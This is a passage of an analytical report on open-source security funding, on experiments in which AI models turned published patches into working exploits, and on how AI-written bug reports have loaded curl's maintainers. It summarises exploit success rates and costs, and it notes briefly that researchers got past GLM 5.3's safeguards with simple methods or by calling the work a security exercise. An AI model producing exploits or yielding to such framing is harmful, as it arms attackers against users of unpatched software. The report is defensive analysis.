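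The funding gap for open-source maintenance is the cost of the reviews, fixes and releases that projects need, minus what people already spend on them. The $8.8 trillion estimate would not measure this gap even if it were exact, because the code already exists and nobody has to pay to replace it. The estimate also rises whenever another company adopts a library, even if that adds no work for its maintainers.

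That cost is easier to judge from the study's finding that about 3,000 developers, 5% of those who worked on the packages, created 96% of the value to users. Employing all of them full time at $200,000 a year would cost $600 million, which is a large sum for a charity but tiny compared with $8.8 trillion. This is only a rough guide to scale, because many of the 3,000 already have employers who pay for this work, and some projects need additional people.

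### What companies and governments pay

Companies already spend far more than $600 million a year on open source. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) describes a survey of 501 organisations that together reported investing $1.7 billion a year, which the researchers extrapolated to $7.7 billion for all organisations. The estimate is uncertain because many respondents did not know how many hours their staff spent on open source. The survey was also distributed through mailing lists run by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and similar bodies, so it mostly reached organisations already interested in open source.

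Labour by the organisations' own employees and contractors made up 86% of the investment. These workers may be maintainers, or they may add features their employer wants and leave the upkeep to someone else. Of the $162 million that respondents gave in cash, 4% (about $6.5 million) went directly to maintainers. Only 6% of organisations called comprehensive security audits a priority. The money appears to be going mainly to each company's own needs, as Varian's model would predict, and much less to work that benefits everyone.

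Several schemes try to pay for that shared work. After Heartbleed, a group of technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative at the Linux Foundation, and the initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. OpenSSF took over its role in 2020.

| Scheme | Began | Who pays | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | 2014 | Technology companies | About $3.9 million pledged at first, over three years |
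| Alpha-Omega | 2022 | Google and Microsoft, later also Amazon | $5 million at the start, nearly $6 million in grants in 2024 |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, at first the Sovereign Tech Fund | 2022 | German government | About €24 million committed by late 2024 |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | 2024 | GitHub and corporate partners | $1.25 million at the start, $10,000 per project |
| Linux Foundation security grants | 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million |

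Alpha-Omega is an OpenSSF project that pays for security work on critical open-source software. According to OpenSSF, in 2024 the project helped staff security teams at ten organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, and paid for work on the Linux kernel. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March that Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage the newest grants together. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance as well as security work. One of its larger contracts, worth nearly €600,000, went to Log4j.

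The $12.5 million would employ about 60 engineers for a year at $200,000 each, and GitHub's $10,000 would pay one engineer for less than three weeks. GitHub also offers its grant recipients training and advice, which may help a lone maintainer more than the cash. One-off grants are poorly suited to maintenance, which has to be done every year.

Funders also have to decide which projects to help. An organisation with paid staff can write applications and manage contracts, while a single volunteer with a neglected library may not know that a funding scheme exists. The census helps by showing which packages companies use most, but a popular package may already have enough maintainers, so a funder would need to check that too.

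### Whether thin staffing predicts worse security

The case for these schemes depends on the assumption that more people and money make code safer. This is plausible, and the Heartbleed and XZ incidents support it, but comparisons across many projects give mixed results.

Tidelift reports that paid maintainers are 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. Part of this difference arises because nearly a third of the sample were Tidelift partners, whom the company pays to follow such practices. Tidelift also has an interest in the result. A practice such as publishing a security policy may not lead to fewer flaws.

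Code with more contributors can also have more known flaws. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined the Linux kernel in an edition of Red Hat's system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability than files with fewer contributors. Too many people working on one file may cause mistakes, but files that attract many developers also tend to be large, complicated and important, so the comparison cannot show that removing developers would make the kernel safer.

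In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2023) used scores from OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automated tool that checks projects for signs of good practice, to predict how many vulnerabilities JavaScript and Python packages had. Regular maintenance and code review were among the most useful predictors. But the models explained only about a tenth of the variation, and packages with better overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

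Popular packages tend to have more maintainers and better scores, but they also attract more researchers looking for bugs, so good practices probably did not cause those extra flaws. AI tools could weaken the effect of popularity on the number of flaws found if researchers used them to search popular and obscure code equally thoroughly.

Fix times would be a better measure, because a project needs enough people to respond to a report whether or not it has many flaws, but the evidence on fix times is also limited. Segal and colleagues found a link between a project's activity and publishing its own advisories, but this does not show that active projects fix flaws faster. Even if they do, the reason may be clearer reports or more users who can help.

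A convincing test of funding's effect would compare similar projects before and after some of them received money, and measure how many flaws people reported and how long flaws survived. Without that, the strongest evidence for funding remains individual cases such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Understaffing clearly contributed to those incidents, but its average effect across thousands of projects is unknown.

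### More work for the same people in 2026

Language models have made code much easier to write, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a 2026 article that makes this argument, written by six authors for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. The six accept that AI-written contributions may improve, but expect the volume to keep people busy even then.

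They also explain why faster discovery of flaws puts pressure on many projects at once. An application may contain a library that contains another library, and each may need its own fix and release. If a fix has to pass through four projects and each takes a week, the last project releases it after four weeks. If one project's maintainer is absent, the projects after it can be delayed, even if the other three are well funded.

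The Linux Foundation's revenue was $292 million in 2024, compared with $2.4 million for the Apache Software Foundation. Money is spread unevenly among open-source organisations, but these figures don't measure how much reaches maintainers. The Linux Foundation's revenue covers many activities, and Alpha-Omega's grants that year were equal to about 2% of it.

The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports on a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Among maintainers, 59% said contributions had grown since generative AI became common, rising to 69% on large projects. They judged 25% of proposed code changes to be low-quality "AI slop", or 31% on large projects. These are estimates, and some contributions were poor before AI, so the 25% may not all be extra work. Maintainers also have to deal with AI-written vulnerability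 reports.

Maintainers of large projects, which in this survey had more than 50 contributors, complained most about slow reviews and named burnout as their main worry, even though their projects have more reviewers (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Paying for more contributors may therefore not help unless some of them are trusted to review and approve changes.

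AI can reduce the load as well. Three in four maintainers already use it to help review contributions, and people who use AI say it cuts their review time by more than 40%. If it saved 40% on every contribution, contributions could rise by two-thirds before reviewers' total work increased. But the saving is smaller on difficult changes, and about one in five developers say AI slows them down on the hardest tasks. Difficult changes are probably also where an expert reviewer matters most for security.

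Companies and projects that use open-source code also have more maintenance to do. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed 308 people who work on security. They reported that AI sped up their security work by 17%, but that false alarms from scanning tools increased their workload by 30%. At least some of them seem to have responded to an open invitation, the foundation's *AI Security Survey* (2026), so they may be more worried about AI than others in similar jobs.

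Abby Kearns, whose company ActiveState helped fund the research, describes more of the results in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Of the organisations and projects surveyed, 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code, while 16% said the opposite. Each added package brings updates to install and another group of maintainers to rely on. Among practitioners, 83% were concerned about the volume of updates, and 44% felt prepared for it.

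When asked why fixes wait, 28% of respondents named the risk of breaking something and 22% named lack of time. Beattie and colleagues modelled the trade-off behind the first reason in 2002. Hiring more people to install updates would not remove that trade-off, but better testing might. Among teams with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. But organisations that can afford such a role probably also have more staff and better tools, so creating the role might not close the gap.

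## Experiments: how quickly AI turns a published fix into an attack

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given the CVE descriptions and 7% without them. None of the other models exploited any.

Three experiments in 2026 tested whether a model can build an attack from the fix itself. One came from Anthropic, another from four universities, and the third from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They differ in how much help the model got and what counted as success.

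### From a crash to a working exploit

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic started with 18 security fixes that Mozilla shipped for its Firefox browser in February and March 2026. All 18 were in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of that component from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see Mozilla's description of the flaw.

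The first task was to write a proof of concept. To confirm that it triggered the right flaw, it had to crash the old version but not the repaired one. With three tries per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, and the older Opus 4.5 on 2.

The second task was to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file outside the component's reach. Mythos Preview did this for 8 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 2, and two other models for one each. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour and its eighth about 12 hours. These are best-case times, because for each flaw the researchers added the model's fastest time for a proof of concept to its fastest time for an exploit. A single attempt would probably take longer and might fail. In a separate test with 50 tries per flaw, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept on every try for only 7 of the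 18 flaws.

The Windows experiment used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Like Copy Fail, each could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 18 and full exploits for 8. No other model completed an exploit, though Opus 4.8 used 15 of the flaws to crash the system and came close to an exploit in several tries.

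Some press coverage blurred the difference between crashes and exploits. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview generated its first "proof-of-concept exploit" for Windows within 31 minutes, but that was the time to the first crash. The same article counts crashes and exploits separately, and puts the slowest exploit at about 5.7 hours. All 18 proof-of-concept crashes for Windows cost about $2,200 in model usage fees, or roughly $120 each, while the 8 exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

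Microsoft publishes a rating of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which administrators can use to decide which updates can wait. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview wrote proofs of concept for 13 of these. A crash does not prove a rating wrong, because the ratings concern exploits, but the model also built a full exploit for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", the lower of those two ratings. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human researchers and may have to revise them.

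### Programs without source code

Keeping the source code private did not protect Windows much in this test. Mythos Preview exploited 38% of the Windows flaws and 44% of the Firefox flaws. However, the two sets contained different kinds of flaw, and the model had help with Windows. Microsoft publishes a short advisory on each flaw and the names of many functions in its compiled files. The researchers also supplied a reconstruction of the source code and a list of the functions that had changed, which took about two hours of computing to prepare.

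In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) withheld most of this help. They compiled old and repaired versions of programs from 53 open-source projects to make 100 tasks, each built around a real past vulnerability. They removed the function names and gave the models no source code or description of the flaw. The fix was usually mixed with unrelated changes, since the median update altered about 1,000 lines of source code in some 30 files.

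The researchers tested three agents, which are language models with tools that let them run programs and work through many steps. To recover a vulnerability, an agent had to write a proof of concept that affected only the old version. To exploit a program, it had to retrieve a secret from another machine running the old version.

| Agent and model | Vulnerabilities recovered | Programs exploited | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
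|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | $38 | 5.8 hours |

The agents differed much less in finding the flaw than in exploiting it. Of the 22 programs that at least one agent exploited, Codex got no further than a crash on 2, Claude on 13 and Kimi on 17. Large, complicated programs were no safer. Codex produced exploits for 27.5% of the most complex tasks and 15% of the simplest.

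The 20% counts attacks that used any flaw Codex found in the old version, not only the one the patch fixed. Wijayadi and colleagues read all 26 successful attempts by the agents. In 17, the difference between the two versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited. In 7 others, the patch influenced the search less directly, for example when Codex decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to use and looked for a better one. The patch's role in the remaining 2 was unclear.

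To measure how much the patch helps, the researchers ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the repaired version. Codex exploited 5 programs (25%) with it and 2 (10%) without it, a difference that could be chance. The evidence that the patch helps Codex find the flaw is more convincing, since it found 18 of the 20 flaws with the repaired version and 11 without it.

Written descriptions helped GPT-4 greatly in 2024 but added little here. On 50 tasks where Codex already had both versions, its exploitation rate was 24% without a description of the flaw and 20% with one. A strong model may therefore no longer need the details that some vendors withhold when they publish a fix.

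Ordinary protections still seem to help. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. Codex then exploited only 2. It would probably have failed on some of the others even without the protections, because it often fails on a program it has exploited before. In a test with three attempts at each of 20 programs, it exploited 5 at least once but, judging by the published averages, none all three times. Wijayadi and colleagues also warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the protections.

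The tasks cover only memory errors, which are mistakes in how a program handles the computer's memory. Log4Shell and the Struts flaw that let attackers into Equifax were not memory errors, so the results may not apply to flaws like those.

### Attacking a browser before its fix ships

The Anthropic researchers picked out each Firefox fix for the model and tested one component outside the browser. Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements, so a real attacker must first find them among its many public code changes. The attacker must then get past the browser's other defences.

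*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that included both steps. The researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. They gave it a current version of Firefox, some simple tools, and the information that was public on the day that version came out. According to KIberblick's German article on the study, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and it then worked without further help.

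GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The full report, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), calls these "one-click" exploits because the victim only has to open the page. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took about 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

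Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. KIberblick reports that GLM 5.3 found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. These attacks therefore combined an unshipped fix with a zero-day. The six successes are also not fully independent, because attacks on several versions used the same second flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers expect this to make similar attacks substantially harder, but have not established whether GLM 5.3 could find a replacement flaw.

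Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand better instructions or a more capable open-weight model, and according to KIberblick they explicitly decline to conclude that Chrome is safer. They had spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests, and used the same set-up for Chrome. That set-up may have suited Firefox better, and Chrome may also be harder to attack. Either way, the experiment demonstrates a cheap attack on one browser, and the result may not carry over to others.

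### Release delay, installation delay and cost

The experiments cover different parts of the patch gap. Both Firefox tests concern the release delay, because Mozilla's code is public before the update ships. The Windows test concerns the installation delay, and CyberBinGym imitates the same situation with compiled open-source programs.

| Experiment | What the model received | Part of the patch gap | Exploits built | Cost per exploit |
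|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | The source code of each fix | Release delay | 8 of 18 flaws | Not published |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Compiled files and Microsoft's advisory | Installation delay | 8 of 21 flaws | About $2,000 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Compiled programs only | Installation delay | 20 of 100 programs | About $140 |
| Ament and colleagues | Public source code and other public information | Release delay | 6 of 6 Firefox versions | About $1,000 |

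For the 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test, the median release delay was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. The calculation is retrospective, because they used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. GLM 5.3, by contrast, worked against versions that were current that autumn. An exploit developed during the release delay keeps working through the installation delay, until the user restarts the browser with the new version.

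For Windows, the researchers compared their results with Autopatch, a Microsoft service that automatically updates companies' computers. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of machines, and it forces a restart on day 11. The exposure formula from the economic theory gives a rough estimate of how long machines would be exposed. If each machine were protected as soon as Autopatch offered it the update, an exploit that appeared after 14 days would leave the average machine exposed for about 45 minutes, and one that appeared after six hours would leave it exposed for about 2.8 days. The true figures would be higher because of the wait for a restart.

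The costs per exploit are hard to compare. The $140 for CyberBinGym is what Codex spent on all 100 tasks divided by its 20 successes. It is low partly because most targets were much smaller than Windows or a browser, and Codex did worse once the researchers added standard protections. Epoch AI's $1,000 leaves out the preparation, but dividing the total Firefox spending by the six versions gives more than $16,000 each. An attacker could spend less by skipping the research and would have to prepare only once, so the average cost would fall with every new version attacked.

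Even the higher figures are small compared with the cost of weeks of an expert's time. If, as argued earlier, attackers ignore a flaw when an exploit costs more than a break-in would earn, then lowering the cost of an exploit to a few thousand dollars would make many more flaws worth using.

### From N-days to "N-hours"

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the term "N-day" has become "dangerously misleading" and that "N-hour" is more accurate. They argue that writing the exploit used to be the step that held attackers back, but a model can now do it in hours, so monthly updates and slow rollouts no longer give users enough protection. For comparison, they cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, and Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw for which a public exploit took about two weeks.

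The experiments show that AI can produce an exploit within hours, but that it fails on many flaws. Mythos Preview failed to exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows ones, so the statement that one person can turn "a month's worth of patches into working exploits in a single afternoon" is overstated. Finishing in an afternoon would also require running all the attempts at the same time. But an attacker needs only one working exploit, and more attempts would probably produce more of them. On a set of 20 CyberBinGym programs, Codex exploited an average of about 12% with a single attempt and 25% with three.

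The claim that anyone could do this with "a few thousand dollars and API access" was premature in June, at least for Windows. Only Mythos Preview had built Windows exploits, and Anthropic was restricting it to trusted defenders. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards on its public models for the tests. The claim became more accurate two months later with GLM 5.3, though Epoch AI's tests of that model's use of patches have covered only open-source browsers.

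The comparison with the past is also uneven. Mandiant's figures and the Citrix Bleed date are calendar times, which include any days when nobody was working on an exploit, whereas Mythos Preview's hours include only working time, starting when it received the patch. Skilled people could already be fast when they chose to be. Nine of Mandiant's 25 flaws took less than a month, and the attackers who studied VMware's updates in 2022 needed at most 48 hours.

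The time AI needs to turn a fix into an attack also depends on the target. It took one to 12 hours against a single component of Firefox, while GLM 5.3 took between half a day and two days against the whole browser.

### The steps between an exploit and a break-in

An exploit is only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which takes time and resources. None of the three experiments measured these steps, and nobody was defending the systems involved. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Epoch AI's web page works only if someone visits it. In CyberBinGym, the agent could already reach the machine running the vulnerable program.

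Other tests cover some of what happens after the first break-in. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes simulated company networks that a model must work through. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, the attacker starts inside the network, there are no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

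The steps these experiments leave out limit how much faster exploit-writing can shorten the time to exploit. Suppose attacks used to begin 30 days after a fix, and writing the exploit took 20 of those days. Cutting the writing to half a day would bring the attack forward to day 10 or 11. If writing had taken only 3 of the 30 days, the attack would still come on about day 27. AI may speed up the other steps too, but these experiments cannot show by how much. Attackers may also have more usable exploits than they have time to deploy. Exploit-writing could therefore get much faster while observed attack times change little, which is roughly what the public records for 2026 show.

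### How soon anyone can run such a model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy. Until open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, defenders can therefore use a new ability while its developer still controls who else has it.

For open-weight models released in 2026, estimates of the lag in hacking ability fall between four and seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025:

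| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Several | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM 5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM 5.3, August 2026 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
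| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 4 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM 5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The October figure comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which compares models on an index of hacking ability. The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The lag there is nearer five months if counted to November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. The estimates use different tests, so the move from seven months to four may not be a trend.

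Open-weight models lag slightly less on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

When AISI published its July estimate, it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April, but they soon did. Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of what the model could do, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM 5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Its results in Anthropic's exploit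 tests were close to Mythos Preview's, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Results still vary a lot by test. Kimi K3 built no exploits in CyberBinGym's main test, while GLM 5.3 exploited every Firefox version in Epoch AI's test. The tests used different models, but Epoch AI had also spent heavily on preparing its set-up. A low score on a standard test may therefore understate what someone with a particular target and a large budget could do.

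GLM 5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but Epoch AI's researchers also met no refusals from GLM 5.3 or any company hosting it when they described their work to the model as a security exercise. Open-weight models may also be cheaper to run. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated the cost at about $6 per task for GLM 5.2 and $15 for Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices.

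Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This head start helps only if fixes for those flaws reach users' machines before similar models are available to everyone. A head start of four to seven months is enough for a browser that updates itself, but it makes no difference for equipment that no longer gets fixes. That is short for the 12 common programs in Kotzias and colleagues' study, whose fixes took more than six months on average to reach 90% of companies' vulnerable machines.

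## Field reports: what AI-generated bug reports do to maintainers

In an open-source project, repairing a flaw found by an AI model starts with a maintainer reading a report. Some of the most detailed public accounts of how AI has changed this job come from curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. The project usually estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion copies in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

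### From false reports to a flood of real ones

In September 2025 curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers and was getting three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Somebody usually replied within an hour, but deciding whether a report was right took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several people. According to Stenberg, fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. He complained of an endless stream of AI "slop" that sometimes took a long time to disprove.

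Stenberg (2026) examined one of these false reports in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function identified as the cause did not exist, and the crash and debugging session were made up.

AI was already useful to people who worked with the maintainers. By October 2025 the team had gone through 809 possible problems listed by two AI scanning companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, and the team fixed them, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, his weekly newsletter.

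At the time, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Rewards encourage people to look for flaws, but they also give anyone with a chatbot a reason to send in guesses. The team ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved from HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, to GitHub. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 12 February that fewer reports were coming in, though some were still false. GitHub's reporting system worked less well for the team, so they returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the rewards.

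The reports that followed were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI use. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, and many of the others described genuine bugs. At these rates, the team went from confirming about one vulnerability every six weeks to about one a week.

Ending the rewards may have discouraged guesswork, but better models were probably the main reason. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, and it is unlikely that they had all just cancelled a bounty. Money may still attract weak reports, though. GitHub, which kept its bounty programme open, was still getting many reports in May that showed no real security impact, according to Help Net Security's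 *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his time on them. He already worked more than 50 hours a week, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In his newsletter of 5 June, he mentioned apologising to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

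By early May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history, by Stenberg's count. The next three releases, the last in mid-October, fixed 49 more.

The team refused all new vulnerability reports in July, except from companies with a paid support contract. No company bought a new contract that month. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He thought attackers were unlikely to have gained from the pause, but said it was too early to know.

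The problem continued after the pause. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 5 September that the team still had an "extensive queue" and had stopped assessing reports for a few days to get a release out. In mid-October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The team then decided that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) did not expect each report to take less work, but hoped that more people would share the work.

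Opponents of AI often advise Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they are typically accurate, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed. A September report supports him. Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the company's new OSS Scanner, found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading data to it. An attack would have been difficult, but the curl team rated the flaw "high", as it had only two others since 2021. In May, Stenberg had dismissed the excitement about Anthropic's Mythos model as mainly marketing, after a scan of curl using the model found a single minor vulnerability.

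### Why a better report can take longer

If a report describes a function that does not exist, a maintainer can search the code for it and close the report. If a report describes something curl really does, the maintainer has to reproduce it, check whether the documentation already warns about it, and decide whether an attacker could benefit from it. Stenberg said in his talk that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. Many reports are therefore technically correct but wrong about the danger.

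For example, the Mythos scan in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the security team spent hours on them. Three were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

A genuine vulnerability brings more work. The maintainers write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw, agree on its severity, and write a public advisory, while corresponding with the finder. According to Stenberg's talk, reports rarely include a fix, and although writing one is usually quick, the whole process takes hours to days per issue.

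Invented times show how this adds up. Suppose a false report takes half an hour, an ordinary bug three hours and a vulnerability ten:

| Twenty reports | False | Ordinary bugs | Vulnerabilities | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false, as in 2025 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 27 hours |
| Mostly sound, as in 2026 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 61 hours |

With the better reports, maintainers find more vulnerabilities per hour, three in 61 hours instead of one in 27. But the reports take more than twice as long to handle, and if they also arrive twice as often, maintainers have four and a half times as much work.

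Rejecting a report can also take time. In December 2025 the curl team fixed a bug that could matter only in very unlikely conditions, and later decided that it did not deserve a CVE record. The finder appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and the team had to explain its decision in February, May and June before MITRE agreed. Stenberg says the team cannot simply dismiss every minor vulnerability, because finders can appeal and someone else could then issue the record. He also argues against issuing records for harmless flaws, because each record creates work for security teams around the world.

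Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said in May that its security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Maintainers have to understand a report before they can recognise it as a duplicate, and two AI-written accounts of the same flaw may look quite different.

On 5 November, curl received an automated email from Anthropic reporting 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). One of curl's maintainers had signed the project up for the scans. According to Stenberg, the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

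The company wolfSSL, which makes an encryption library, seems to have had a much better experience. According to Lbath and colleagues, 97% of reports there were confirmed, compared with about 5% for curl in 2025. They do not give the number of reports, and the 97% figure comes from wolfSSL's announcement that the company was featured in an Anthropic security initiative.

The two projects may also have counted differently. Of the 45 findings in curl, 11% were vulnerabilities, but 91% were vulnerabilities or bugs. If wolfSSL counted both as confirmed, the two results would be close. Bugs are worth fixing, but they do not need a private investigation by a security team, so the share of correct reports is a poor measure of how much of that team's time they waste.

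### How a backlog grows

Suppose a maintainer has 10 hours a week for security reports and each takes 4 hours, so the maintainer can clear 2.5 a week. If 10 arrive each week, the queue grows by 7.5 a week. After a month it holds 30 reports, and a new one will wait 12 weeks, almost all of the usual 90-day embargo, before anyone starts on a fix. After six months the queue holds 195 reports, and clearing it would take a year and a half even if no more arrived.

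Some remedies slow this growth without stopping it:

| Change | Reports arriving per week | Reports cleared per week | Change in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| A second maintainer with 10 hours | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Each report takes 2 hours instead of 4 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Finders hold back 6 of every 10 | 4 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Finders hold back 6 of every 10, and each report takes 2 hours | 4 | 5 | −1 |

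The table overstates how much time screening would save. Finders would mostly hold back false reports, which are often the quickest to reject, so the remaining reports would take longer than average. Asking finders to include a short explanation, a way to reproduce the flaw and a draft patch would offset some of that extra time. Stenberg says that even a patch that is 80% of the way to a fix is valuable.

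A backlog of reports does less harm if maintainers can spot the worst flaws as soon as they are reported. The curl team confirmed the serious flaw from September within hours, despite its backlog, and then brought the next release forward by two weeks. In Stenberg's experience, people who report flaws almost never understate them, so a serious flaw is unlikely to be labeled minor. Exaggeration is common, though, and if most reports are exaggerated, maintainers still have to read them all to find a flaw that is as serious as reported.

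Producing reports costs far less than reading them. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools for software developers. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, before anyone fixed a problem. Someone who pays for both the scan and the review will stop scanning when the results are no longer worth reading, but an outsider who pays only for the scan has no such reason to stop. The time a bad report wastes is a negative externality, like the harm an unpatched machine does to other sites.

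### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues collected fix rates from eight programmes that report bugs and vulnerabilities. They call reports "curated" if finders send a selected few and "bulk" if finders send large numbers. Anthropic appears twice because an outside firm reviewed some of its reports first, while others went directly to maintainers.

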